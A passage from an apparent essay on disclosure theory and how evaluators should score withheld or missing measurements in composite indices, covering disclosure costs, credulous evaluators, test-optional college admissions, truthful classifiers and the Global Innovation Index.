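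*Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2012) points out that silent agents have the lowest possible average score at the equilibrium cut-off. If a tenth of the agents have no measurement, that average is 24.0. It would be 28.7 if the others withheld everything below 10, and 29.5 if they withheld everything below 50. No other pattern of concealment can bring the average below 24.0, because adding someone to the silent group lowers its average only if that person scores below it. An evaluator who imputes less than 24.0, such as zero, is therefore assuming a lower average than any behaviour by the agents could produce.

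A zero is thus too harsh whenever some agents may be unable to produce a measurement and not all of those agents would score zero. It is least accurate when agents expect it, because everyone with a measurement above zero then discloses it and only agents without one remain silent. In the worked example, the true average of these silent agents is 50, so the zero takes 15 points off their composite scores. An evaluator might still announce a zero in advance to encourage disclosure, but could not defend it as an estimate.

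Agents that cannot measure a dimension are often weak on it, as would happen if poorer countries had worse statistical offices. Suppose agents without a measurement average 30 while the rest still average 50. The imputed value then falls from 41.4 to 26.5 if half of the agents lack a measurement, and from 24.0 to 17.0 if a tenth do. These reductions are substantial, but the right value to impute is still well above zero.

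The evaluator also has to know u. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski note that Dye assumes the market has a belief about u but doesn't explain where it comes from. One way to estimate u is from the share of agents who stay silent, which is √u in the model. If 30 per cent stay silent, the evaluator can infer that about 9 per cent have no measurement and impute 23.1. This estimate relies on values being evenly spread and on agents reasoning as they do in the model, so it would be safer to audit some of the silent agents and count how many have no measurement.

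Missing measurements would be easier to interpret if agents without a measurement could prove that they have none. They would then receive the average for unmeasured agents, and silence from the rest would unravel as before. A surgeon with only 20 operations can prove it because the evaluator sees the number of cases, but the owner of an old house can hardly prove that no surveyor has ever visited. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes the same difficulty in finance. An investor does not know how long a fund traded before it opened to the public, so its manager can omit early years of low returns and present the rest as the complete record.

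Concealment can come to light later. Suppose half of the agents have no measurement, and an agent with a measured 25 withholds it and receives 41.4. An outside report then shows that the agent's true value is below 30. The evaluator now faces the same problem on a scale that ends at 30, so the imputed value drops to 0.414 × 30 = 12.4. The agent now has reason to disclose its 25, which is higher than the imputed value, but doing so shows that it had the result all along, unless it could have obtained it in the meantime. Jung and Kwon describe this pattern in companies that disclose only after investors have learned bad news from elsewhere.

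### When disclosure has a cost

An agent that has a measurement may still find it expensive to disclose, because an auditor charges to certify it or because competitors could use it. Boyan Jovanovic, in 1982, and Robert Verrecchia, in 1983, showed that agents then withhold results below a threshold. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) counts this finding as one of the two classic limits on unravelling, along with Dye's.

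Suppose every agent has a measurement, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and disclosing reduces an agent's payoff by c points on that scale. Agents disclose if they score above a cut-off t. An agent exactly at the cut-off gets t − c by disclosing and t/2, the silent group's average, by staying silent. It is indifferent between the two, so t = 2c and the evaluator should impute c. If c is 10, agents below 20 stay silent and the evaluator should impute 10. If c is more than 50, nobody discloses and the evaluator learns nothing from silence.

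A dimension's weight matters here, as it did for penalties. A cost worth three composite points equals 10 points on a dimension weighted 0.3 but 60 points on one weighted 0.05. Four in five agents disclose the first dimension and none disclose the second, so silence on a minor dimension is much weaker evidence of a bad result.

Agents also stay silent more often when results are noisy. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, reports that Verrecchia showed the threshold for disclosure rises with the cost of disclosure and falls when the information is more precise. A precise result moves the evaluator's opinion further, so the agent gains more from disclosing a good one. Suppose a result is so noisy that the evaluator moves only halfway from 50 towards it, so that estimates range from 25 to 75. With a disclosure cost of 10 points, agents with estimates below 45 stay silent. They make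 up 40 per cent of all agents instead of 20, and the evaluator should impute 35 to them. A surgeon with few cases might withhold a fairly ordinary death rate because publishing it would do little good.

On a continuous scale that starts at zero, even a tiny disclosure cost stops unravelling short of the bottom, but with coarse grades it may not. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full unravelling fails only if some agents would be worse off after paying the cost than if they had revealed the worst result for free. Suppose the possible grades are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, each equally common, and disclosure costs 10. An agent with 25 keeps 15 after paying, which beats zero, so only agents with a grade of 0 stay silent. If the cost is 15, two outcomes are possible. If the evaluator reads silence as 0, an agent with 25 discloses and keeps 10. If the evaluator reads silence as 12.5, the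 same agent stays silent, and 12.5 is the average of the grades 0 and 25. Either expectation is self-confirming, so theory alone does not determine which value to impute.

Disclosure costs and inability to measure usually occur together. If a tenth of the agents have no measurement and disclosure costs the others 10 points, the cut-off is 35.4 and the imputed value is 25.4. Compared with free disclosure, the share of agents who stay silent rises from 31.6 to 41.9 per cent, but the value an evaluator should infer from silence barely changes. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) combines cost and inability in a model where values are distributed differently, and finds that a cut-off exists at every level of cost as long as some agents cannot disclose. Several cut-offs are possible in a narrow range where such agents are very rare.

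Concealment can carry a penalty, for instance when customers complain about an agent that won't publish. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) models this with a negative cost of disclosure. If the penalty is 10 points and a tenth of the agents have no measurement, those with results above 15.4 disclose. The correct imputed value is again 25.4, slightly higher than it would be if agents could disclose or conceal without penalty. The penalty leads some agents with poor results to disclose, so a larger proportion of the silent agents have no measurement. It is therefore a mistake for an evaluator to punish silence more severely and also think worse of those who stay silent.

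Agents can also withhold the date of a measurement. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* examines exact measurements of a quantity that drifts over time and tends to return to its average. A fresh result is then worth more than an old one, but the difference between one age and the next shrinks as results get older. If certifying the date costs anything, the cost exceeds the gain for sufficiently old results, so only agents with fresher results pay for it. An evaluator who sees an undated hygiene certificate should therefore suspect that the inspection took place long ago, but cannot tell how long ago.

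### Pass marks

Contrary to the assumption so far, an extra point often brings the agent no benefit, because the evaluator only decides whether to grant a licence, pay a bonus or buy the product. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) analyses such decisions, in which the evaluator chooses among a few actions, and notes that agents may succeed in withholding some information even when disclosure is free and everyone knows they have it.

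Suppose an evaluator pays a bonus to any agent with an expected value of at least 60, and values are again spread evenly from 0 to 100. Every agent with a value of 20 or more truthfully states that its value is at least 20. Those agents' values average 60, so they all receive the bonus. An agent with a value of 90 has no reason to be more specific, since it gets paid anyway. Agents between 20 and 60, 40 per cent of the total, receive a bonus they would not have received under full disclosure.

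This outcome depends on what the parties expect. If the evaluator took "at least 20" to mean exactly 20, as in Grossman's box of apples, agents above 60 would report their exact results to secure the bonus, and the vague claim would earn nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria. An evaluator with a pass mark therefore can't assume that strong agents will disclose more and so expose weak ones, as they would if payment rose with every point.

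### Evaluators who are not sceptical enough

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested in the laboratory the psychological premise that evaluators draw the right conclusion from silence. Participants played a simple game in which a sender decides whether to disclose private information and a receiver then acts on what was or wasn't disclosed. The researchers also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and receivers what they believed.

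Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. Receivers' actions closely matched their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged the hidden information rather than failing to act on a correct judgement. Because senders predicted receivers well, confusion on their part is unlikely to explain the incomplete unravelling, and they withheld information because they benefited from doing so.

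Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when participants did not get repeated feedback. Someone who buys lunch every day from a restaurant that hides its hygiene mark may learn from experience, but the compiler of an international index rarely learns the true value behind a blank. However, professional evaluators have more time and more at stake than participants in a laboratory game, so the size of their error may be different.

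Even a small share of credulous users gives agents with low scores a reason to withhold them. Suppose every agent has a measurement and disclosure is free, but a share n of the score's users treat a blank as an average result of 50. If agents scoring below a cut-off t stay silent, the other users correctly assign them their group's average, t/2. If agents care about the average opinion of all users, the cut-off satisfies t = 50n + (1 − n)t/2, which gives t = 100n/(1 + n). With one credulous user in five, agents below 16.7 stay silent. Their true average is 8.3, so the credulous users overrate them by more than 40 points on average. If half of the users are credulous, the cut-off rises to 33.3.

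Later work also points to a lack of scepticism, but does not show how large it is in general. Farina and colleagues (2026) ran a different experiment on selective disclosure, in which they varied how much evidence senders had and how many pieces senders could show. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) read both this experiment and the earlier one as evidence that people correct for selection, but too little.

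Cao and Sun model the extreme case of a receiver who averages whatever is shown as if nobody had selected it. A composite score that leaves out missing dimensions does the same calculation. In their example, a fifth of all observations equal 9 and the rest equal 4, so the true average is 5. An advocate for a high figure shows only the nines, and the receiver arrives at 9. If an opponent shows an equal number of fours, the receiver arrives at 6.5. Cao and Sun's remedy is to give both sides equal space, with a fixed share for each observation that stays empty if the observation is withheld. The first advocate then fills a fifth of its space and the second fills four-fifths, which brings the average back to 5. A credulous evaluator can therefore reach the right answer if someone with the opposite interest holds comparable evidence, but few scored agents have such an opponent.

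University admissions show how hard it is, outside the laboratory, to tell which premise of the unravelling argument has failed. Many American colleges let applicants decide whether to submit their test scores. According to *Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2024), fewer than half of early-decision applicants in autumn 2022 reportedly submitted scores, whereas full unravelling would have led all of them to do so. Some applicants may not have taken a test, and some may have expected admissions officers to be lenient about a missing score. The paper adds that unravelling need not occur because a college can commit in advance to how it will treat missing scores.

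## Scoring rules announced in advance for withheld measurements

If a college announces how it will treat a missing test score and keeps to that rule, applicants no longer have to guess what the college will infer when they withhold a score, which is the guesswork behind unravelling. They only compare their own score with the one the college will substitute. Compilers of international indices are in much the same position as the college, because they publish a method and then apply it.

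### The disclosure condition

Write K again for the weighted sum of an agent's other dimensions, m for the weight of the dimension in question, and v for the imputed value that the announced rule gives to a blank. An agent that reveals a measurement x gets K + mx, and an agent that withholds it gets K + mv. Since m is positive, revealing the measurement is better exactly when

x > v.

This *disclosure condition* holds if the agent has a measurement, knows v, can reveal x at no cost and wants the highest possible composite score. A smaller weight reduces what the agent can gain by withholding the measurement, but doesn't change the cut-off for a given v.

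The table applies the condition to a group of agents that all score 80 on a dimension with a weight of 0.4 and 60 on a dimension with a weight of 0.3. Their values on the third dimension, which also has a weight of 0.3, are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| Announced rule | Imputed value | Agents that withhold | Average value withheld | Average excess in their composite scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
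| Zero | 0 | None | – | – |
| Estimate of 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 7.5 |
| Exclusion, then a deduction of 5 points | 54.8 | 54.8% | 27.4 | 8.2 |
| Exclusion | 71.4 | 71.4% | 35.7 | 10.7 |

Only agents below 50 choose to withhold, so an evaluator that assigns them 50, the true average of the whole group, overrates them by an average of 25 points on that dimension. The estimate would be right on average if measurements were missing at random. Lowering the imputed value with a penalty reduces the number of agents that withhold, and no agent gains by withholding once that value is zero.

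Exclusion gives a larger advantage to agents that are already ahead, because their cut-off for withholding is higher. Averaged over all possible third values, the option to withhold adds 7.7 composite points for the agent with scores of 80 and 60, but 1.9 for one with 40 and 30. If the rule instead replaced a withheld value with an estimate of 50, the option would add 3.75 points for either agent.

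Filling blanks with the reporting agents' average causes a different problem if the evaluator recalculates the average for each edition. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everybody reports at first, so the average is 50. Agents below 50 then withhold, and the reported average rises to 75. In the next edition, agents below 75 withhold and the average rises to 87.5. Dessein and colleagues describe the end point in college admissions, where a college that promises to treat non-submitters like the average submitter receives no scores at all. In practice, agents that always report would hold the average down.

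### Why a college would let applicants withhold scores

An evaluator that wants to see every existing measurement could announce that it will score a blank as the lowest value on the scale. Many American colleges instead promise that a missing test score will not count against an applicant. In 2019, a third of the more than 900 colleges that accepted the Common Application, a shared application form, did not require scores. That share rose to 95 per cent in the 2021–22 season, during the pandemic, and most colleges have kept the policy.

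In *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, Dessein, Frankel and Kartik argue that it is hard to explain why colleges adopt test-optional policies. They prove that a college can reproduce the results of any such policy while requiring every applicant to submit a score. Applicants mark on the form whether they would have submitted their score if given the choice. The college ignores the scores of those who mark "no" and treats these applicants as it would have treated non-submitters. Applicants have the same incentives to study and apply as before, and no reason to answer dishonestly, so the outcome doesn't change. But the college now has every score and can switch to a better policy if there is one.

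The proof allows for groups with different score distributions and for hidden differences in the cost of preparing for the test. A college that wants more students from poor neighbourhoods can therefore adjust those students' scores for their circumstances instead of ignoring the scores.

The proof rests on assumptions, and Dessein and colleagues discuss how they might fail. Applicants must spend three hours on the test and pay a $60 fee, which is waived for low-income students, but these burdens seem small outside a pandemic. Some applicants may refuse on principle to apply where a test is compulsory. Admissions officers may give scores more weight than the college would like. A college may also want to raise its own composite score. If only applicants with good results submit them, the college reports a higher average and rises in any ranking that uses it. A 2022 review by Dynarski and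 others, which Dessein and colleagues cite, concluded that test-optional policies had done little to increase diversity or the number of applications but may have helped colleges in the rankings.

### Social pressure and the choice of an imputed score

In their own model, Dessein and colleagues attribute the policy to social pressure. The college announces an *imputation rule*, which sets the score it will assign to a non-submitter with given grades, background and activities. It also announces which scores it will accept, and treats an imputed score exactly like a submitted one. Applicants follow the disclosure condition. An outside public, called society in the model, has its own opinion of who deserves a place. Society cannot see withheld scores, but it knows that they tend to be low and judges non-submitters by their true average score. When the college makes a decision that society opposes,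 the college is worse off in proportion to what society would gain from the opposite decision.

Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and society wants to admit everyone above 40. If a college admits everyone and the scores are visible, 40 per cent of those admitted fall below society's bar, by 20 points on average, so society's disagreement with the college averages 0.4 × 20 = 8 points per applicant. If nobody sees the scores, society judges every applicant by the average of 50 and agrees with their admission, so the disagreement is zero. Hiding the scores also helps a college that rejects everyone, since it reduces the disagreement from 18 points to 10. Disagreement falls in both cases because society can judge only the group's average, in which an applicant with 90 offsets an applicant with 10.

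A college that wants only applicants above 60 can do even better by letting them choose whether to submit scores. It treats a missing score as 60 and rejects everyone at or below 60. Applicants who don't submit scores average 30, so society agrees with their rejection, and it also agrees with the admission of everyone above 60. If scores were compulsory, the college would lose 2 points per applicant by making the same decisions, because society would object to the rejection of those between 40 and 60. A college that gave society's view as much weight as its own would then lower its bar to 50, so applicants between 50 and 60 are worse off under the test-optional policy.

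Dessein and colleagues show that this pattern holds whenever the college can freely choose the imputation rule. Groups that the college judges more strictly than society does can only lose from the policy, groups that it judges more leniently can only gain, and society never gains.

The college itself cannot lose, because it can always impute a score so low that everybody submits, which amounts to compulsory testing. If it instead imputes the highest possible score, nobody submits and the college is in effect ignoring the test.

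This guarantee disappears when the imputation rule is fixed in advance. Dartmouth College, for instance, promised in 2020 to review applications "without second-guessing the omission or presence of a testing element". Dessein and colleagues interpret such promises as a rule of *no adverse inference*, which assigns a non-submitter the average score of all applicants with the same grades and background, including those who submit. This is like replacing a country's missing value with the average of similar countries.

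Suppose this rule gives non-submitters 50, there is no social pressure, and the college wants to admit everyone who scores above 40. Applicants with 50 or less withhold their scores, which average 25, so the college rejects them all, including those between 40 and 50. If its threshold were 20, it would admit the whole group, including those below 20. When a fixed rule deprives the college of useful information, the college is better off requiring scores if social pressure is weak enough or its preferences are close enough to society's. The rule also tends to help applicants with low scores and excellent records in other areas, and to hurt those with middling scores and records. This resembles the effect of excluding an unmeasured dimension from a composite score.

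The model's key assumption is that society judges the college only on the information the college has. If society considered every score the college could have requested, admitting everyone without seeing their scores would draw as much disapproval as admitting everyone after seeing them. The assumption may be less safe for a published index, where critics can see the blank cells and ask why the compiler accepted them.

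Recent events do not settle whether the explanation is right. Dartmouth and Johns Hopkins now require test scores again, citing what they learned from their own data about the tests' value. This is consistent with the model if the data brought their preferences closer to the public's. It is equally consistent with the simpler view that going test-optional was a mistake, which the companion paper does not rule out.

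There is better evidence that applicants respond to the imputed score. McManus, Howell and Hurwitz, cited by Dessein and colleagues, studied the 2021–22 admissions season and found that students withheld low scores, taking into account their other results and each college's selectivity and stated policy. But some applicants mistakenly withheld scores that might have tripled their chances of admission, according to a Dartmouth professor. An agent that misjudges the imputed score v uses the wrong cut-off. Such mistakes are likely to be common when v comes from a method such as expectation–maximisation, because the result depends on what everyone else reports.

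### Classifiers that remove the gain from withholding

Every applicant in the admissions model has a test score. When some people have no measurement, filling the gap with a very low value also punishes those who are hiding nothing. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for *classifiers*, which are rules that accept or reject each case. In its example, a college takes scores from two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Some applicants take both and report only the better result, and the college can't distinguish them from applicants who took only one. If every applicant had taken both tests, the college could force them all to report both scores by rejecting incomplete applications.

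Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier *truthful* if removing measurements from an application can never turn a rejection into an acceptance. Suppose a college considers SAT and ACT results, each either high or low. It might like to accept applicants who report a high ACT result and no SAT result, but reject those who report a high ACT result and a low SAT result. It cannot do both, because the second group would withhold their SAT results. It has to accept both groups or reject both, and the better choice depends on how large each group is and how suitable its members are. In the paper's example, the most accurate truthful classifier rejects both.

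The team developed three ways to train such classifiers. MINCUT divides all possible applications into accept and reject with the fewest errors, subject to the rule that withholding must never help. It is optimal if the true frequencies are known, but with many features, nearly every new application differs from the past ones, so the past data provide little information about how to classify it.

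HILL-CLIMBING trains several classifiers, each requiring a particular set of measurements, and gives every applicant the most favourable verdict among them. It repeatedly retrains each classifier on the cases that all the others reject, until the errors stop falling. Applicants can still choose which measurements to show, but the training already accounts for this choice.

The third method is a version of logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting an outcome from a weighted sum. It codes every feature as zero or more, enters a blank as zero, and allows no negative weights, so a missing value can never raise the sum. A composite score treats blanks the same way when it scores them as zero on a scale that starts at zero. Unlike an ordinary composite score, this method learns its weights from past cases, including some with values missing for innocent reasons.

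Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested the methods on credit applications from four countries. They balanced each data set so that guessing would be right about half the time, deleted a fifth of the values at random to imitate innocent gaps, and averaged the results of 100 runs. They compared truthful reporting with reporting by applicants who withhold values whenever doing so improves their outcome. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions when the regressions used all features, with numerical values grouped into categories. *Mean imputation* here fills a blank with the feature's average or most common value.

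| Data | Mean imputation, truthful reporting | Mean imputation, strategic withholding | Truthful regression, either kind of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9 | 72.3 | 80.5 |
| Germany | 65.9 | 55.4 | 65.3 |
| Poland | 78.3 | 50.3 | 77.3 |
| Taiwan | 69.7 | 50.1 | 66.7 |

The truthful regression loses 0.4 to 3 percentage points when nobody withholds strategically, and gains 8 to 27 when applicants do. On the Polish and Taiwanese data, withholding made mean imputation no better than guessing. MINCUT also did little better than guessing when it had to use all the features, but did well with four features grouped into categories.

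The results are even worse for the method closest to exclusion, which trains a separate model for each combination of available measurements. With four features, its accuracy on the Australian data fell from 80.8 to 54.5 per cent once applicants withheld strategically. Mean imputation with the same four features fell only from 79.6 to 79.1 per cent. The values it filled in happened to count against applicants, so they had little reason to withhold anything, as the disclosure condition predicts.

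These losses are probably larger than a lender would see in practice, because the simulated applicants know the classifier and respond to it perfectly. The experiment also deletes values at random, whereas people who are missing data for innocent reasons often differ from others in ways that matter. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt people with more missing data, and compare them to immigrants who cannot get a credit card because they have no credit history. They regard this as partly unavoidable, because if applicants could succeed with no data, everyone could succeed by withholding theirs.

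Designers of most composite scores have no later outcome, such as loan repayment, to use in learning the weights. They can still check whether revealing a measurement could ever lower an agent's score. On a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better, counting a missing measurement as zero ensures that revealing it never lowers the score. Excluding the missing measurement doesn't ensure this, and neither does replacing it with an estimate above zero. Penalizing the estimate works only if the penalty reduces it to zero.

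### Where the weight of a withheld measurement goes

An agent that can withhold several measurements gains even more from exclusion, because each low value it drops raises the average that the others must exceed to be worth reporting. In the worked example, an agent with 80, 60 and 40 scores 62 if it reports everything, 71.4 if it leaves out the 40, and 80 if it also leaves out the 60. If nothing limits the number of blanks, every agent does best by reporting only its highest value. A rule that requires measurements for at least 65 per cent of the total weight would limit this agent to 71.4.

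Exclusion has this effect because it moves the weight of a withheld measurement to the measurements that remain. Cao and Sun examine a similar choice in their model of two opposed advocates. In their example of nines and fours, giving both sides equal space leads the receiver to the true average of 5 only because the weight of a withheld observation is lost. The nines are rare, and each carries only its own small weight. If the advocates can instead move unused weight to the observations they show, the nines get half the total weight and the fours get the other half, so the receiver arrives at 6.5.

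Moving the weight does more damage when the evidence covers a continuous range. Cao and Sun show that each advocate then presents only its most extreme observations. With equal shares and a scale from 0 to 100, the receiver's answer approaches 50 whatever the truth is. If even a small part of the unused weight moves, the advocates change what they withhold, and the upward advocate starts to hide some observations that lie above the receiver's answer. Selection still does harm when weights expire. If the evidence is spread evenly around the truth, the receiver's answer is right on average in large samples, but its variance is 25 per cent higher than under full disclosure.

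This model applies only partly to composite scores, mainly because a scored agent seldom faces an opponent with its own evidence. Cao and Sun's formula removes a withheld observation's weight from both the numerator and the denominator of the average. With a single advocate, expiry therefore has the same effect as exclusion, and the receiver arrives at 9 either way. Expiry helps only because the opponent's weight stays in the average. The model's observations are also repeated measurements of one quantity, while a composite's dimensions are different properties, so a rare high value in a composite need not be misleading.

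One of Cao and Sun's extensions carries over more directly because its algebra does not need an opponent. They let the receiver fill each empty slot with a fixed benchmark, but give the benchmark only a fraction λ of the slot's weight. An agent that wants a high score then reveals a value only if it exceeds

λ × benchmark + (1 − λ) × current score.

This rule is equivalent to exclusion when λ = 0 and to a fixed estimate when λ = 1. For the agent with 80 and 60, a benchmark of 50 at half weight gives a composite score of 67.6 and a cut-off of 58.8. The cut-off would be 71.4 under exclusion and 50 under the full estimate. A full-weight estimate keeps the cut-off at 50 however many measurements the agent withholds, which removes the incentive to show only the best one.

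### Non-reporting in the Global Innovation Index

The Global Innovation Index excludes missing values from its scores, which in theory gives economies a reason to withhold low ones. Saisana, Neves and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2021 Global Innovation Index*, and the 2025 audit both acknowledge this incentive. The 2021 audit adds that, after 14 editions, the index's developers had not encountered any deliberate non-reporting strategy.

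There are reasons to think this is at least roughly true. A government can withhold only the figures it controls, and withholding them from an index usually means withholding them from everyone else who uses them. The gain in score is also small. In the 2021 edition, 81 indicators formed 21 groups, so a typical group had about four. Suppose an economy would score 20 on one indicator in a group where its other three average 50. Leaving that indicator out raises the group's average from 42.5 to 50. Each group is one of three in a pillar, and the pillars that measure inputs to innovation each make up a tenth of the index, so the overall score rises by about 0.25 points. For an output indicator, the gain is about 0.6 points. A college applicant who withholds a single test score may have much more at stake.

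An economy with many blanks can still benefit considerably when missing values are excluded from its score. When Saisana and colleagues replaced the missing values with expectation–maximisation estimates, Tanzania fell from 90th to 111th place overall, and from 65th to 104th on outputs. Togo rose from 129th to 105th on outputs. An economy that withholds figures strategically should leave blanks that raise its rank, so Togo's result suggests that at least some gaps have other causes. Tanzania's fall does not show that anyone there withheld a figure. The estimates are based on values that economies did report, so they would be too high if economies with worse results tended to withhold them.

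The developers' statement covers only what they have noticed, and withholding leaves little evidence. If each case of deliberate withholding had a 5 per cent chance of being detected, the probability that twenty cases would all go undetected would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Fourteen editions also provide less evidence than fourteen independent checks would, because a government that hides the same figure every year may be no easier to catch in the tenth year than in the first.

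The statement is evidence against open or widespread manipulation, which the developers would probably have heard about from their contacts with data providers. It is much weaker evidence against occasional withholding by a few economies. A stronger test would check whether missing values that later became public were lower than those of similar economies that had reported. The compilers could also announce a penalty for blanks on some indicators and see whether supposedly nonexistent figures appeared. Neither test would detect a government that never orders the survey because it expects a poor result, since it has no figure to withhold.

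## When agents make a dimension measurable

Before an agent can reveal or withhold a result, it may have to decide whether to pay for a measurement without knowing the outcome. The missing-value rule also affects this decision, because it sets the score the agent gets if it does not measure. Depending on the rule, this can encourage or discourage measurement.

### The gain from measuring

Write m again for the weight of the unmeasured dimension, v for its imputed value and x for the value that a measurement would show. The agent doesn't know x but has some idea of how likely each value is, and E[…] stands for the average over those possibilities. Without a measurement, the composite score is K + mv. An agent that may keep a bad result secret will reveal x only if it is above v, so its expected gain from measuring is

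m·E[max(x − v, 0)].

An agent that must publish whatever it finds ends up with K + mx, and its expected gain is

m·(E[x] − v).

In both cases, the agent measures the dimension when the gain exceeds the cost, converted into composite points. The table shows the gains for the agent with scores of 80 and 60 on its measured dimensions, when the third has a weight of 0.3. The agent considers every value of the third dimension from 0 to 100 equally likely, so E[max(x − v, 0)] = (100 − v)²/200.

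| Rule | Imputed value | Gain if bad results may stay secret | Gain if the agent must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Estimate of 50 | 50 | 3.75 | 0 |
| Exclusion, then a deduction of 5 points | 54.8 | 3.1 | −1.4 |
| Exclusion | 71.4 | 1.2 | −6.4 |

Suppose measuring a dimension costs an agent the equivalent of 2 composite points. If the evaluator scores an unmeasured dimension as zero, the agent measures it whether or not it has to publish the result. If the evaluator scores it as 50, the agent measures it only if it can hide a bad result. If the evaluator excludes it from the composite, the agent doesn't measure it, and if it had to publish the result, it wouldn't measure it even if doing so were free.

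When agents must publish their results, measuring raises an agent's expected score only if it expects a value above the imputed one. Imputing zero therefore encourages measurement, imputing the average is neutral, and excluding the dimension discourages measurement for any agent that expects to do worse on it than on the others. If agents can keep results secret, measuring can't lower their scores, but the gain may be too small to cover the cost.

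Under exclusion, weaker agents still have a reason to measure. The agent with 40 and 30 has an imputed value of only 35.7, so it gains 6.2 points by measuring if it can keep the result secret and 4.3 if it cannot. If values on the three dimensions are unrelated, exclusion therefore discourages measurement mostly among agents with good results on the other dimensions.

If agents can keep their results secret, measuring is also more attractive the less they know about their own value. An agent that is sure its value lies between 40 and 60, with an estimate of 50, can expect to gain 0.75 points from measuring, compared with 3.75 if it knew less. If publication is compulsory, only the expected value matters, and the expected gain is zero in both cases.

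Where no agent can buy an accepted measurement, as with kindness in nursing homes, a zero costs agents points without producing any information.

### Voluntary and compulsory disclosure

If the evaluator has not announced a rule, the imputed value depends on how many agents the evaluator thinks have measured the dimension. This leads to a paradox that Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*. Sellers who can test their products do so and disclose the results when disclosure is voluntary, but might fail to when it is mandatory.

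Requiring sellers to disclose test results can discourage them from testing. Suppose tests are free, values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers cannot see whether a seller has tested. If disclosure is voluntary, every seller tests, because a secret test can only help. Buyers know this, so the value they impute to silent sellers falls to zero, and sellers disclose everything. If disclosure is mandatory, a silent seller must not have tested, so buyers impute the average of 50. The expected gain from testing is then 50 − 50 = 0, and even a tiny cost would be enough to prevent it.

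An evaluator who demands every existing result and fills the remaining blanks with the average may receive very few results. In a related model, from *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), the agent would like to commit to acquiring no information. If it can gather evidence secretly and at low cost, however, it cannot resist doing so, and the evaluator benefits.

When tests are costly, each agent's decision also depends on what the others do. If a share u of agents has not tested, the imputed value under voluntary disclosure is 100√u/(1 + √u), as in Dye's model, and the gain from a secret test is 50/(1 + √u)² points on the dimension's own scale. The gain is 12.5 points if nobody else tests, 17.2 if half of the others do and 50 if they all do. If a test costs 20 points, nobody testing and everyone testing are therefore both equilibria. The average agent receives 50 points in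 either case, but is 20 points worse off after the cost of the test when everyone tests.

Whether that money is wasted depends on what people can do with the results. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes mere foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of the item for sale. If a composite score only divides a fixed bonus among hospitals, a test that changes only their shares is a waste for the hospitals as a group. If patients use the result to choose a safer hospital, or the hospital uses it to correct a fault, the test has social value that may justify its cost.

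Shavell concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to acquire information, and that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, discuss this result using a house that may have water under its foundations. Suppose the house is worth 100 if the ground is dry and 60 if it is wet, with equal chances. A buyer who knows the ground is dry can also build an office there, which adds 10 after costs. A survey raises the expected value of the property by 5, because half the time it makes the office possible.

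If the seller has to disclose the survey, the house sells for 110 or 60, an average of 85, compared with 80 without a survey. The seller gains 5, which is what the information is worth to society, and so orders a survey only when it costs less than that. If the seller may hide a bad result and buyers don't expect surveys, the house sells for 110 or 80, an average of 95, so the seller would pay up to 15 for information worth at most 5. If buyers expect every seller to order a survey, a house with no disclosed survey sells for only 60, and the gain from ordering one rises to 25.

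Shavell found that letting buyers keep silent about what they learn may be necessary to give them an incentive to investigate. A mining company would have little reason to look for ore under a farmer's field if it had to report what it found before making an offer. The same may be true of an investor who pays to measure a company's pollution in order to trade on the result.

Shavell's result for sellers assumes that buyer and seller know equally little before the survey and that the seller has all the bargaining power. Bar-Gill and Porat drop the assumption of equal knowledge. An owner who has lived in a house for ten years often has some idea whether there is water underneath. Compulsory disclosure then leads some owners to survey only to keep buyers from thinking their houses are worse than they are. When the information is mainly useful for repairing defects, compulsory disclosure also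 deters the owners who most need a survey, because they prefer to let buyers think their houses are better than they are.

Filling blanks in a composite score with an average value can lead only the stronger agents to measure. Suppose half the agents expect a value of 70 on a dimension and the other half expect 30, the evaluator fills blanks with 50, and results must be public. If the dimension has a weight of 0.3, measuring it raises the stronger agents' composite scores by 6 points and lowers the weaker agents' by 6, ignoring the expense of measurement, so only the stronger agents measure it. If the evaluator then lowers the imputed value to 30, the weaker agents no longer lose points by measuring, but they still gain none. An evaluator who needs their results has to impute less than 30, pay for the measurements or make them compulsory.

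In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, compulsory disclosure remains more efficient than voluntary disclosure. Voluntary disclosure can be more efficient if survey costs vary between owners, if buyers can make repairs without knowing whether there is a defect, or if owners can invest before they sell. Bar-Gill and Porat also propose requiring disclosure only after the contract is concluded, which gives owners more reason to investigate than full compulsory disclosure does, but less than a right to silence does. An evaluator could copy this rule by paying a bonus first and publishing the underlying results afterwards.

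A right to silence is also hard to protect. Bar-Gill and Porat point out that a buyer could ask whether the seller had investigated and found bad news. If the seller must answer truthfully, disclosure is no longer voluntary. An evaluator that wants agents to test freely would have to avoid asking whether they have tested or what they found.

### When the evaluator does not know that a metric exists

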